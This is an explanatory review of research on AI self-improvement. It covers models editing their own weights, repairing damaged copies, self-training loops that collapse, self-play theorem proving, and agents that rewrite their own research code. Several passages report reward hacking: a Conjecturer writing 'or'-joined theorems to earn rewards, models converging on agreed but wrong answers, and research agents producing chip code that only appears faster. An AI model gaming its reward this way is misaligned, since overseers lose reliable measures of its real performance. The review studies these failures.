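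### A model edits itself

Takehi and colleagues left testing a model that edits itself to later work. Fan and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights. The model began each session with its graded answers to 256 practice problems. It could run code, test its edits and read its own internal signals on chosen texts. It could run code up to 200 times and run itself up to 20 times. Each run of itself, called a forward pass, could cover a batch of a hundred or more answers. The copy of the model doing the editing kept its original weights throughout, so a bad edit could not affect its judgement.

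The model judged its edits with paired tests, which compare answers with and without the edit using the same seed. In the last test of one session, 14 answers were right only with the edit and 4 only without it. Two runs of the same model with the same seed can still diverge, so a lopsided count like this one is more informative than any single answer that changes.

At the start of that session, 80.5% of the model's answers reached the 4,096-token limit before they were finished, but 96% of the finished answers were correct. The model concluded that its reasoning was sound but too long. It compared its internal signals on finished and unfinished answers and edited the late layers, where they differed most, but its tests showed that these edits mostly did harm. It then tried layer 8 of 64. It computed a direction from 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers and removed 5% of that direction from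 the layer's two output matrices.

On the practice problems, this edit raised accuracy from 22.4% to 29.6%. On 490 held-out problems, with a limit of 16,384 tokens, it raised accuracy by only 1.1 points, from 57.2% to 58.3%. A smaller gain on new problems would be expected, because the model had chosen the edit partly for its results on the practice problems. The longer limit also left fewer unfinished answers for the edit to fix.

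Fan and colleagues then ran eight sessions under a second protocol. The model could compare up to four edits in one pass. Before it submitted an edit, a program tested the edit on 256 practice problems withheld from the session. The model saw the result and decided whether to submit the edit or withdraw it.

| Session | Edit | Change on the 256 reserved problems | Change on the 490 held-out problems |
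|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised a memory setting by 3.0 in seven layers | +2.5 points | +0.5 points |
| 2 | Reversed one direction in layer 63 (α = 5) | +6.6 | +4.0 |
| 3, 4 and 7 | None kept | | |
| 5 | Raised a different memory setting in layer 62 | +0.2 | Withdrawn |
| 6 | Lowered that setting in nine layers | +0.2 | Withdrawn |
| 8 | Raised the setting from session 1 by 0.5 in 48 layers | +2.5 | +6.6 |

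The gains in sessions 2 and 8 are far too large to be due to chance. The check on reserved problems stopped two useless edits, but it predicted the size of a gain poorly. The edits from sessions 1 and 8 both scored 2.5 points on the check, with a standard error of 1.2, although session 1's edit did almost nothing on new problems and session 8's helped the most. Keeping only the edit with the highest score on the check would have meant choosing session 2's edit instead of session 8's.

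### Where the gains came from

The memory setting changed in session 8 belongs to the model's linear-attention layers, which keep a running summary of the text so far. According to the model, raising it makes older content fade faster, so that long reasoning gets stuck less. This edit, the most successful one, added the same number to the setting in every linear-attention layer, so it did not require the model to work out what individual weights do.

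Before the edit, 33.6% of answers to the held-out problems ran out of tokens. Afterwards, 26.1% did, and session 2's edit brought the figure to 28.8%. Dividing the number of correct answers by the number that finished gives 86% for the original model and 86% for both edited ones. The edits apparently made the model finish more often without making its finished answers any more reliable. (The newly finished answers probably belong to harder problems, so a small improvement in reasoning could be hidden in these figures.)

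This is still a real improvement, since the edited model solves more problems with the same token limit. But if every answer finished and accuracy among finished answers stayed the same, the model would score only 86%. The true limit is probably lower because the remaining problems are harder. Like sharpening, the edit makes better use of what the model can already do.

Fan and colleagues tested these edits only on mathematics, so they would not have noticed damage to other abilities. A change that makes older text fade faster could plausibly make the model worse at recalling details from a long document. Astra's edit of the smaller model also improved instruction following, but looping had been causing that model to lose answers there too.

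People also supplied more of the method than the phrase "rewrite its own weights" suggests. In the opening message, they told the model to look first at its wrong and unfinished answers and to find the components behind the failure. They also gave it ready-made functions, including one for computing the direction between two groups of signals and one for computing W − αuuᵀW, which supplied most of the recipe for the edit to layer 8. The model still had to choose the layer, the answers to compare and the strength, and session 8 did not use that recipe. In every session, both the model's own tests and the final check used reference answers as an external signal.

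### Repairing a damaged copy

When an edit fails, either the model cannot rewrite weights well or no rewrite would have helped. To tell these explanations apart, Fan and colleagues created a fault they knew an edit could fix. In a copy of the 27B model, they replaced eight rows of one matrix with random numbers with 200 times the spread of its normal weights. The copy then solved none of 200 held-out problems. The undamaged model had to repair the copy, knowing only that some values were corrupt.

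The model first tried to repair the earliest layers, but its edits there failed. It then compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the median weight. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and no more than about 162 in any other. The model capped the extreme weights in the damaged matrix and in 19 others, which raised accuracy from 0% to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. When the researchers applied only the change to the damaged matrix, accuracy reached 55.0%, so the 19 unnecessary changes had lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points.

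The model developed the repair using only text problems, but the repaired copy also recovered most of its performance on images. Across six image benchmarks, it scored 70.2%, compared with 7.3% before the repair and 84.3% for the undamaged model. This is the best evidence that the model can trace a failure to its cause in the weights, because an edit fitted only to the text problems would be unlikely to restore the ability to read images.

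However, damage severe enough to break the model was also easy to spot. Noise at 60 times the normal spread had barely affected accuracy, so the repair only had to shrink the random numbers, without recovering the original ones, and capping did this. The setting is also a little artificial as an example of self-repair, since a system with an intact copy of itself to do the work could restore its weights from that copy.

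### Whether the ability grows with scale

Fan and colleagues gave the same tasks to three smaller models from the same family. Each had one session on its own weights and one on a damaged copy. The table compares their sessions with the 27B model's session at the same 16,384-token limit.

| Weights | Code runs that failed | Edit of its own weights | Damaged copy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 90% | None | No edit |
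| 4 billion | 12% | Withdrawn; the edited model solved nothing in any test | 0% |
| 9 billion | 37% | Submitted; accuracy fell from 47.5% to 0% | 0% |
| 27 billion | 25% | Withdrawn | 33.0% |

The 2B model wrote that it had no weights it could edit. The 4B and 9B models mostly added random noise to theirs. The 4B model ran 17 paired tests, and the edited version failed in all of them, but the model kept adding edits until its session ended. The 9B model tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not show that it was losing accuracy. The 27B model measured its internal signals before editing and dropped edits that failed. On this evidence, Fan and colleagues argue that the ability emerges with scale, and that a larger model mainly adds better experiments around the edit.

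The repair sessions support them, because all four models worked under the same conditions and only the largest succeeded. The evidence on self-improvement is weaker. Under the token limit that all four models shared, the 27B model also withdrew its edit, so none of them improved itself. The 27B model's gains came from later sessions with a limit of 4,096 tokens, which reduced the compute each test needed, and it had many more attempts than the others. One session per task at each smaller size is too few to estimate how often a 9B model would succeed in eight tries. The four models also come from one developer, and the largest may differ from the rest in its training as well as its size.

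Some support comes from outside that family. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested models on 42 tasks in reading, repairing, writing or compressing weights. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.535, ahead of the less capable Sonnet 5.5 (0.466) and Haiku 5.5 (0.402). But even the best agents could not yet patch language models or tell an impossible edit from a hard one, so the looping in Qwen's models may be an unusually easy fault to fix. The skill may also come largely from programming ability. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) found that models could write a game strategy as ordinary code before they could write it as weights.

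### Foreseeing the effect of an edit

A model that could predict what an edit would do could skip most of the testing, which takes up much of each session. The 27B model showed little sign of this ability. Its first guess about where to edit was wrong both in the repair and in the session that ended at layer 8, and in three of the eight later sessions everything it tried failed its own tests. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an edit that raises a benchmark score may come from search rather than understanding. The 27B model seems to have combined the two, since it had reasons for the edits it tried but relied on tests to find out which reasons were right.

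Research on how well models predict their own behaviour supports the same conclusion. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tested models' predictions about themselves, such as whether a change to a prompt would alter their answer. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 623 to a school mathematics problem, and both predicted that their answer would stay the same if a short misleading statement were inserted. With the statement inserted, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini in all ten. In another example, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated a 92% chance that its code would use certain built-in functions, but only one of five samples did.

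Raw accuracy on such questions can mislead, because if a model's answers change in only 5% of cases, always predicting "no change" is right 95% of the time. Zeng and colleagues therefore measured how much better each model did than the best simple rule of that kind. Models beat the rule but were far from perfect, and more capable models were not consistently better. Reinforcement learning on these questions raised the overall scores of models from three open families, and some of the improvement carried over to types of question they had not been trained on. But the trained models did not consistently show privileged access to their own workings.

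These questions were about altered prompts, and the effects of altered weights are probably harder to predict. If self-prediction does not improve reliably with general capability, a stronger model will still have to test its edits, however good its ideas are. Each round of improvement would then take at least as long as the testing. A session currently takes a few hours on one chip.

### Eight sessions from one starting point

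Fan and colleagues plot the accuracy of the model in use after each of the eight sessions. It rises from 57.2% to 57.8%, then 61.3%, and finally 63.8%, and never falls. Every session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the one before it, so the curve does not show a model improving itself repeatedly. The procedure did not require a new edit to beat the last. The sessions differed only in their random seeds, and three different gains fall in rising order by chance one time in six.

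The eight sessions are more useful as evidence about repeatability. Two produced clear gains, one produced a gain too small to distinguish from zero, and five changed nothing. The average gain was 1.4 points per session. Two sessions under an earlier version of the protocol also ended without an edit. Fan and colleagues report no sessions after the eighth, so the curve doesn't show how long improvement could continue.

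Showing accumulation would require applying a second edit on top of the first. The edits from sessions 2 and 8 change different weights, so one model could contain both. But their gains might not add up, since both target the same unfinished answers.

Showing that the edited model is better at improving models would require a swap test, in which the model from session 8 and the original each edit fresh copies of the original weights. The edited model might do better, because editing involves long chains of reasoning and it gets stuck less often, but its edit had nothing to do with analyzing weights. Such edits also cannot make the model larger, because each new matrix must have the same shape as the old one, so they cannot provide the advantage that scale seems to bring. If results varied between sessions about as much as before, reliably detecting even a doubling of the average gain would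 take roughly 50 sessions with each improver. At about three hours a session, that is about 300 hours on a single chip.

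## Experiments with repeated rounds of self-training

In most self-training, unlike in Fan and colleagues' sessions, each round starts from the model that the previous round produced. Researchers have run such loops for two to two hundred rounds. Most loops stopped improving early, and how early depended largely on how the system chose which answers to reward.

### Checking and answering

A person may need several minutes to make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8, using each number once, but only seconds to check that 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) works. If checking is also easier than answering for a model, the model can generate many answers, check them, and train on those that pass.

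Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, and a perfect verifier checks eight independent attempts at each problem. The model would find correct answers to about 83% of the problems (1 − 0.8⁸) and could train on those. It would find fewer if its failures were concentrated in certain problems. A model that solves half the problems 40% of the time and never solves the rest also averages 20%, but eight attempts would give it correct answers to only about 49% of the problems, and no number of attempts would take it past 50%.

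Real verifiers make mistakes. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If 20 out of 100 answers are correct, it accepts 18 correct answers and 24 wrong ones, so 43% of the accepted answers are correct. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this increase from 20% to 43% the generation-verification gap. More generally, the gap is the accuracy of a model's answers after a verifier has filtered or reweighted them, minus their accuracy before. Training on the accepted answers should raise the model's accuracy by about the size of the gap, if the model learns to reproduce them well. If a verifier accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero and training on the accepted answers should not improve accuracy.

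Song and colleagues measured the gap by having models check their own answers, 128 per problem. On mathematics problems, the smallest models had almost no gap. Among larger models, the gap as a share of the room left for improvement grew with the computing power used to train them. When one model answered and another checked, a stronger checker widened the gap, while a stronger answerer narrowed it because the stronger answerer's errors were harder to spot.

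How much a model gains from checking its own answers also depends on the task. Qwen2-72B answered 41% of a set of trivia questions correctly, and checking raised that by less than one point, since a model that never learned a fact can't check it either. On small Sudoku puzzles, the same model was right 8.8% of the time, and checking added 17 points. The Qwen2 versions with seven billion weights or fewer gained almost nothing on Sudoku because they couldn't carry out the check, even though it only requires looking for repeated digits.

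### How quickly the gap closes

Song and colleagues then ran repeated rounds on GSM8K, the elementary school problems, with four Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion weights. Each model judged its own answers and trained on the ones it accepted. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for all four. They note that this agrees with earlier work, including *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), in which Yuan and colleagues had a model score its own answers and trained it on those scores. Some of the first-round improvement in the two smallest models came from learning to write the answer in the required format.

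The models' answers also became less varied. Over the rounds, the models became more likely to solve a problem when given a few attempts but less likely to solve it when given many. This could happen if a model kept rejecting correct answers because they were unusual.

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the slowdown with two equations. U_s is the model's average uncertainty about its ordinary answers, and U_v is its uncertainty about the answers it picks as the best of several. Training lowers both:

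dU_s/dt = −αE and dU_v/dt = −βE

E grows with the gap U_s − U_v. Sun and colleagues assume α is larger than β, so the ordinary answers catch up with the selected ones and the gap shrinks exponentially.

Suppose U_s starts at 1.0 and U_v at 0.8, and E is proportional to the gap. If the selected answers did not improve (β = 0), U_s would stop at 0.8. If β were half of α, both would end at 0.6, and if it were three-quarters, both would end at 0.2. A model whose checking improves during training can thus gain several times the original gap. If β equalled α, the gap would never close. The equations exclude that case only by assumption, so they describe saturation without proving that it must happen. The curves fit experiments on several models, but they track how sure a model is, not how often it is right.

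Sun and colleagues also considered a loop in which the model received a small amount of outside help with checking. The help improved the final result, and its timing during the run made little difference.

Training can improve a model's ability to check its own answers in at least one setting. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) rewarded Qwen3 models according to the models' own verdicts on their answers to number puzzles like the one with 3, 3, 8 and 8. A version with 1.7 billion weights, already trained to follow instructions, rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. In the versions without that training, the verdicts became less accurate around step 200, as the models found wrong answers that passed their own checks, but then recovered. Few tasks are as easy to check as these puzzles, so the result may not carry over to harder ones.

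### Agreement and confidence as rewards

A model without reference answers can answer a question several times and treat the most common answer as correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) justifies this mathematically by showing that if each answer is independently right with a probability above one half, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of answers grows. With nine such answers, each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 73% of the time.

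When a model gets the right answer in less than half of its attempts, voting can make things worse. The toy model from earlier gives 56 as the answer to 7 × 8 in 27% of its attempts and 54 in the rest. A vote among nine attempts would choose 56 only 7% of the time, so training would nearly always reward the wrong answer. If the wrong answers were scattered over many values, the right one could win with far less than half the votes. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of reward pushes the model's most probable answer towards certainty, whether or not it is correct.

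In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using majority voting over 32 answers per problem. Accuracy on held-out competition problems roughly doubled at its peak, and early progress matched training with reference answers. On a set of about 17,000 hard problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, at about three-quarters of the level eventually reached with reference answers, and then collapsed, while training with reference answers continued to produce slow gains. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text and then gave almost the same final answer to every question, which earned the maximum reward because its answers agreed.

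*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, which after 846 steps answered 0 both to a question about dissolving sugar and to one about a spinning wheel. In the sugar problem, it had worked out the correct answer, 68.4 grams, before writing 0. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that models that had collapsed under majority voting did about as well on other tasks as before, probably because the collapse affected their final answers more than their reasoning. Training that rewarded models for confidence damaged them more widely.

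He and colleagues compared five rewards of these kinds on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Accuracy rose and then fell with all of them, for different reasons. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, since every additional word lowers it. Rewarding low uncertainty per word led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Majority voting was among the slowest to fail. He and colleagues then combined the most stable settings they had found, but the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

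The researchers also trained the model on one problem at a time. In 22 of 25 cases, training only made the model's most likely answer more likely. In the other three, the most likely answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. This effect, called sharpening, explains why the starting model mattered so much. A base model from Meta's Llama family failed by step 40, while a Qwen model with extra training on worked reasoning stayed stable throughout.

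Over 600 steps, the model remained stable when trained on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. It improved on held-out problems after training on 32 problems where the majority answer was nearly always wrong. It did not learn correct answers from those problems, so the improvement may have come from changes in formatting, which *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found to be the main effect of short training runs.

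Some self-training loops with partial supervision seem to work better. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), a model started with some labelled problems, and its labels for the others became more accurate in each of three rounds. But models trained only on agreement among their own answers also improve at first, so a longer run would be needed to show whether partial supervision produces more lasting gains.

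### When the checker is right

Checking a model's outputs against reference answers or program tests prevents it from earning rewards by agreeing with itself, but even correct rewards do not guarantee lasting improvement. According to He and colleagues, much of the progress of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 and other reasoning models came from reinforcement learning with rewards checked in this way.

Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on competitive programming problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct program and 0 otherwise. The share of problems it solved on the first attempt rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. That was a single run, but performance also rose and then fell in shorter runs with several seeds and two model sizes. The problems came from the same source throughout, so the decline was not forgetting caused by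 a change of task. In Lin's interpretation, training first strengthened useful habits and then narrowed the model to a few brittle patterns that had happened to earn rewards.

Adding penalties for changing the model too much did not prevent the collapse. Lin also tried ten 20-step runs, each starting where the last had left off. The basic method finished at an average of 11.8%, and stopping each run near its expected peak raised that to 22.2%. GRPO, the algorithm that Zweiger and colleagues had found unstable for SEAL, reached 20.7% but still lost about 17 points between the peak and the end of each run. Since the reward was correct, this looks like a training problem that better methods might fix, rather than a sign that the model had run out of things to learn.

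Older methods show a similar pattern over more rounds. Wang and colleagues ran six self-training methods for 15 rounds each on Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with four billion weights. One of the methods was STaR, which uses reference answers to filter the model's reasoning. Accuracy rose, levelled off and then declined with all six. Li and colleagues' bound on information explains why progress with a fixed set of answers would level off, but a loss of variety better explains the decline.

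### Models that write their own problems

Even a perfect verifier provides no further useful feedback for training once a model always solves some of its problems and never solves the rest. The model can write new problems to maintain a supply of useful ones. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), the model proposes programming tasks and attempts them, and a Python program provides the correct results.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removes that outside check. It trains two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer counts as correct. If a share p of the answers match the most common one, the Challenger's reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, less a penalty for near-duplicate questions. Before the penalty, the reward is 1 at 50% agreement and 0.2 at 90%. This steers the Challenger towards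 questions at the edge of the Solver's ability, but the most common answer is also less likely to be correct on those questions.

Both papers describe their methods as using "zero data", but the term refers only to this stage of training. *Absolute Zero* started with versions of Qwen2.5-7B that had already been trained on a vast amount of human text. Even so, it avoided the work of collecting problems for this stage, whereas one rival method needed 457,000 mathematics problems and 27,000 programming problems.

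Wang and colleagues compared several methods on the same models, with averages over seven mathematics tests:

| Method | What decides which answers are right | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | | 42.6% | 49.3% |
| STaR | Reference answers | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| *Absolute Zero* | Running the code | 46.5% | 52.7% |
| *R-Zero* | Majority vote | 48.9% | 54.7% |
| Wang and colleagues' version of *R-Zero* | Majority vote | 53.6% | 58.9% |

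The methods without an outside check gained the most, which shows that the models had considerable ability that training could bring out without any new information. This does not mean that majority votes are better than real checks, because *Absolute Zero* trained its model on programming, while the tests were in mathematics.

When Wang and colleagues ran the *R-Zero* loop for 15 rounds, accuracy on 500 held-out problems fell from 43.0% in round 4 to 28.9% in round 15. The share of problems the model solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, and the average number of different correct solutions it found per problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4. Their version of the loop gives more weight to material unlike the previous round's and stops when a new round adds little. Adding outside problems after it stopped raised the smaller model's average by another 2.1 points.

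Other self-play systems have varied in how long they kept improving. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), models that learned to answer questions with a search engine peaked within about 50 steps, and later rounds added little or nothing. The image-reasoning model in *MM-Zero* (2026) improved from 50.7% to 54.1% in three rounds and reached 56.6% in the fifth, with no sign of levelling off. But five rounds is a short run, and performance in Wang and colleagues' *R-Zero* loop did not start to decline until round 9.

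*RemoteZero* (2026) gives more direct evidence about why such loops stall. A model that answered questions about satellite and aerial images levelled off by round six when the set of questions stayed fixed. When the researchers doubled the number of questions for each new version, without labelled answers for the additional ones, the model kept improving. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) applies a similar idea to *R-Zero* by showing the Challenger a few human-written examples and mixing human problems into the training.

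How a model filters the problems it writes may matter more than how it is rewarded. In *Survive or Collapse* (2026), a strict filter on new problems kept training stable with every reward the researchers tried, even one based on agreement between answers. Without the filter, no reward kept training stable, including those based on true answers. Giving the question writer access to true answers made a Solver trained on agreement collapse faster, because cleaner problems led it more quickly to answers that agreed but were wrong. The filter's success with agreement rewards complicates He and colleagues' finding that such rewards always fail eventually, since they used a fixed set of problems.

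### Two hundred rounds with a proof checker

The longest run combined self-generated problems with exact checking of the answers. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model trained to write formal proofs, 3,323 theorems to prove. For each theorem the model had not yet proved, a Conjecturer wrote an easier, related one for practice. A Solver attempted every theorem eight times, and the proof checker Lean verified whether each attempt was correct.

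The Conjecturer received no reward for theorems that the Solver never proved, or for the easiest 30%. For the others, the reward was 1 minus the Solver's success rate, so a theorem proved in two of eight attempts gave a reward of 0.75. The program then multiplied this reward by a score from a Guide, which rated how relevant and clearly stated the new theorem was. All three roles started from the same model, and the Guide stayed fixed.

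After 200 rounds, the system had proved more of the theorems than DeepSeek's 671-billion-weight version proved with four attempts at each, but its smaller model had by then made 6.3 million attempts, or about 1,900 per target theorem, counting practice. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same theorems is a fairer comparison. It failed to prove 1,346 of them in 4 million attempts, and self-play eventually proved almost 10% of those. Self-play needed up to 8 million attempts to do this, but it made steady progress on them from the beginning.

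The Guide kept the Conjecturer from exploiting its reward. Without it, more than 80% of the new theorems eventually had conclusions joined by "or", and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the normal length. These theorems were hard enough to earn rewards but helped little with the targets. Bailey and colleagues had written the Guide's instructions after watching a long trial run and correcting the flaws they saw, so the loop's stability depended partly on human judgement. They expect harder problems to require a Guide that also learns.

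In another experiment, the Conjecturer could not learn. The Solver soon mastered the kinds of theorems that the frozen Conjecturer wrote, and the system ended up proving fewer targets than when the Conjecturer could learn. The Conjecturer is part of the improver, so this is evidence that a changing improver can do better over a whole run than a fixed one, although the experiment was not a swap test.

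The gains did not compound. Bailey and colleagues fitted the results with a curve that approaches a ceiling of 67.1% of the theorems, compared with 65.5% without the Guide. Self-play raised the ceiling by about 7% compared with reinforcement learning alone. The run shows that gains can accumulate for far more than two or three rounds, but each additional gain took more computation than the last.

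*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) represents theorems as points in a network, with links between related ones. In theory, the number of proved theorems can grow exponentially if the network is well connected and the prover can learn to prove theorems close to those it already knows. In practice, conjecturers, which propose new theorems for the prover, tend to produce needlessly complicated theorems of little importance, so the paper proposes a measure of diversity to discourage this. Exponential growth in the number of proved theorems also does not mean that the system gets better at improving itself.

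### New abilities or more reliable ones

The theorems that only self-play could prove bear on a dispute about whether reinforcement learning gives models fundamentally new ways of reasoning. Yue and colleagues concluded in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) that it does not. They argued that a trained model stays within the limits of its base model and only reaches correct answers more reliably.

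The main test gives both models many attempts at each problem and counts the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. Researchers call this score pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 20% of the time, and after training it solves 70 of them 95% of the time and never solves the other 30. Its score on a single attempt rises from 20% to about 67%, which makes it far more useful. But with 64 attempts at each problem, the base model would solve practically all 100 and the trained model only 70, because training removed its ability to solve the rest.

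Real results often resemble the toy model's. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes how standard training often raises single-attempt accuracy without increasing the number of problems solved in many attempts, and sometimes reduces that number. The explanation is the same as for the toy model. If every attempt at a problem fails, there is no success to reinforce.

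*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* examined 29 elementary school problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model solved these problems in 23.5% of single attempts, and it solved all 29 when given up to 64 attempts at each. That supports Yue and colleagues, although some of those successes could be lucky guesses, since each answer is a number. The problems were also easy, so the results provide little evidence about what training can do at the limit of a model's ability. The study also found that longer training modestly improved reasoning itself, in addition to the larger effect of formatting.

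Yue and colleagues acknowledge that the limit may come from current training methods, which explore too few kinds of answer or give models too little interaction with an environment. Replies from 2026 build on this. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues that the right sequence of problems can take a model past its original limit, because each step is close enough to the last that some attempts succeed. Bailey and colleagues' practice theorems serve the same purpose. Their system also proved more theorems than repeated sampling from the untrained model, and a model is very unlikely to guess a complete formal proof by luck. So reinforcement learning can extend what a model can do, at least in formal mathematics, but short training on a fixed set of problems mostly makes existing abilities more reliable.

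Greater reliability can still let a model complete new tasks. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 20-step task without an error only 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed 82% of the time, even though it has learned no new kinds of steps. AI research consists largely of long tasks, so greater reliability could make a model better at improving itself. But once nearly every step succeeds, further progress requires steps that the model could not take before.

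## Experiments in which the improved system makes the next improvement

In nearly all self-training loops so far, people designed the recipe, and it stayed the same as the model improved. The argument for runaway improvement is about loops in which the improved system decides what to change next. Several groups built such loops in 2026. Some of their systems improved themselves repeatedly, but few of the experiments tested whether later versions were better at making improvements.

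### A system that takes over its own development

RSI-Env, the environment built by Qu and colleagues, starts with Qwen3.8-27B in a minimal harness that calls the model, runs one command and adds the result to the conversation. The system gets ten rounds of up to three hours each. It can rewrite its harness, write training data and order training runs. The version it submits takes over in the next round and keeps its files and research journal. In four of the runs, the researchers gave the system either no particular goal or a broad one, such as using knowledge more accurately. It saw no benchmark scores and had to devise its own tests. A separate program scored the results on four benchmarks.

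The run on knowledge is the clearest case of one improvement leading to another. The original system correctly answered 82.0% of 500 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. It revised its harness, and the new version scored 85.0%. That version then wrote 48 training examples and fine-tuned its model on them, which raised the score to 88.0%. Because 48 examples are unlikely to have contained the answers to many test questions, the training probably changed how the model approaches a question more than what it knows.

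The same run made the system worse at other tasks. The table shows the final scores of all four runs, including those on AIME 2026 (competition mathematics problems) and Terminal-Bench 2.1 (practical computing tasks).

| Goal | GPQA Diamond (198 questions) | AIME 2026 (30 problems) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) | SimpleQA (500 questions) | Changed its weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 65.2% | 53.3% | 12.4% | 82.0% | |
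| None given | 73.2% | 56.7% | 9.0% | 77.2% | No |
| Reasoning | 69.2% | 53.3% | 6.7% | 80.0% | Yes |
| Using tools | 70.2% | 70.0% | 14.6% | 80.0% | No |
| Knowledge | 53.0% | 66.7% | 5.6% | 88.0% | Yes |

Of the 16 final scores, eight rose, seven fell and one stayed the same. The system had instructions to preserve its other abilities, but it could detect only the losses that its own tests covered. In the knowledge run, the GPQA Diamond score fell by about 24 questions. Qu and colleagues report that score only for the final version, so either the new harness or the training could have caused the loss.

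Several of the gains are also very small. The AIME gain in the run without a goal was one problem, and the Terminal-Bench gain in the run on tools was two tasks. Each step in the knowledge run was a gain of about 15 questions. Each setting had only one run, and runs seem to vary a lot. When the researchers named SimpleQA as the target and let the system request feedback on its score, the system finished at 65.6%, far below where it started.

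Two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, also improved the same starting system from outside. These teachers never changed themselves, and in their eight runs without benchmark feedback they never changed the system's weights. With the knowledge goal, Sol brought SimpleQA to 86.6% and Astra left it at 82.0%, both below what the system reached on its own. The system also beat both teachers on Terminal-Bench when the goal was to use tools. But it worked for 25 to 29 of its 30 hours, whereas Sol stopped after little more than one hour and Astra after four to seven, so the comparison reflects persistence as much as skill.

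The knowledge run meets the requirement for accumulation over two steps, but it is not evidence of an improver gain, because the original system might have written equally good training examples. The researchers could have tested this by having the original system and the version with the new harness each train a separate copy of the original model. Both would need the same journal, because the later version could otherwise do better just by reading notes from earlier rounds.

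### Seven rewrites of a research agent

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* describes AIDE², which provides stronger evidence of repeated gains, although it rewrites an agent's code, not a model's weights. In the inner loop, a research agent receives a program and a measure of its quality, such as training code and the accuracy of the resulting model, and edits the program until it has spent a fixed amount of money. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code, tests the new version on a range of tasks, and keeps it if its average score on data hidden from the research agent beats the best so far. Since every version has the same budget, a higher score means more progress per dollar.

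In an eight-day run, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites. Seven set a new best score, and the average score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco AI, which built AIDE², also has a research agent that its staff developed over two years. That agent scored 0.749. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. These counts alone are weak evidence, because a loop that tries 99 useless changes accepts about four by luck, as Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculated.

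Results are more convincing on four benchmarks that were not used to choose the rewrites, covering programming contests, machine-learning competitions, research code and weather forecasting. The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on all four. In weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the tasks used for selection, it found nearly the same improvement in all three attempts, while the human-built agent found a comparable one at most once. However, the agent from step 47 did better than the final one on two of the four benchmarks, so the later rewrites did not help on every benchmark.

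Much of the gain may come from spending the budget more efficiently. The original agent put the full history of its attempts into each prompt, while the final agent used a short summary. This made typical prompts about 7 times shorter on one benchmark and about 50 times shorter on two others, which left money for more attempts. The final agent also alternated among five styles of solution instead of always refining the best solution so far.

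One addition, a rule for avoiding lucky high scores, never changed which solution the agent chose on the held-out benchmarks. Another fixed a scoring script that failed every test case whenever one of them crashed. The fix was legitimate, but it could have raised the score used for selection without making the agent better at research.

The rewrites also seem to have reduced reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving what it was meant to capture. The agents wrote faster code for AI chips, and the researchers checked whether the code was still faster in a real training program. The original agent's code failed this check in 55% of 38 cases and the final agent's in 32%, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. The selection score had not directly rewarded this reduction in reward hacking.

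The human-built agent drove the outer loop throughout the main run, so the improved agents did not carry out the improvement process themselves. The researchers therefore ran a swap test, which they call an ignition test. Both arms started by improving the agent from step 47, with three runs of 50 steps each. The step-47 agent also drove the outer loop in one arm, and the human-built agent drove it in the other. The average final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively.

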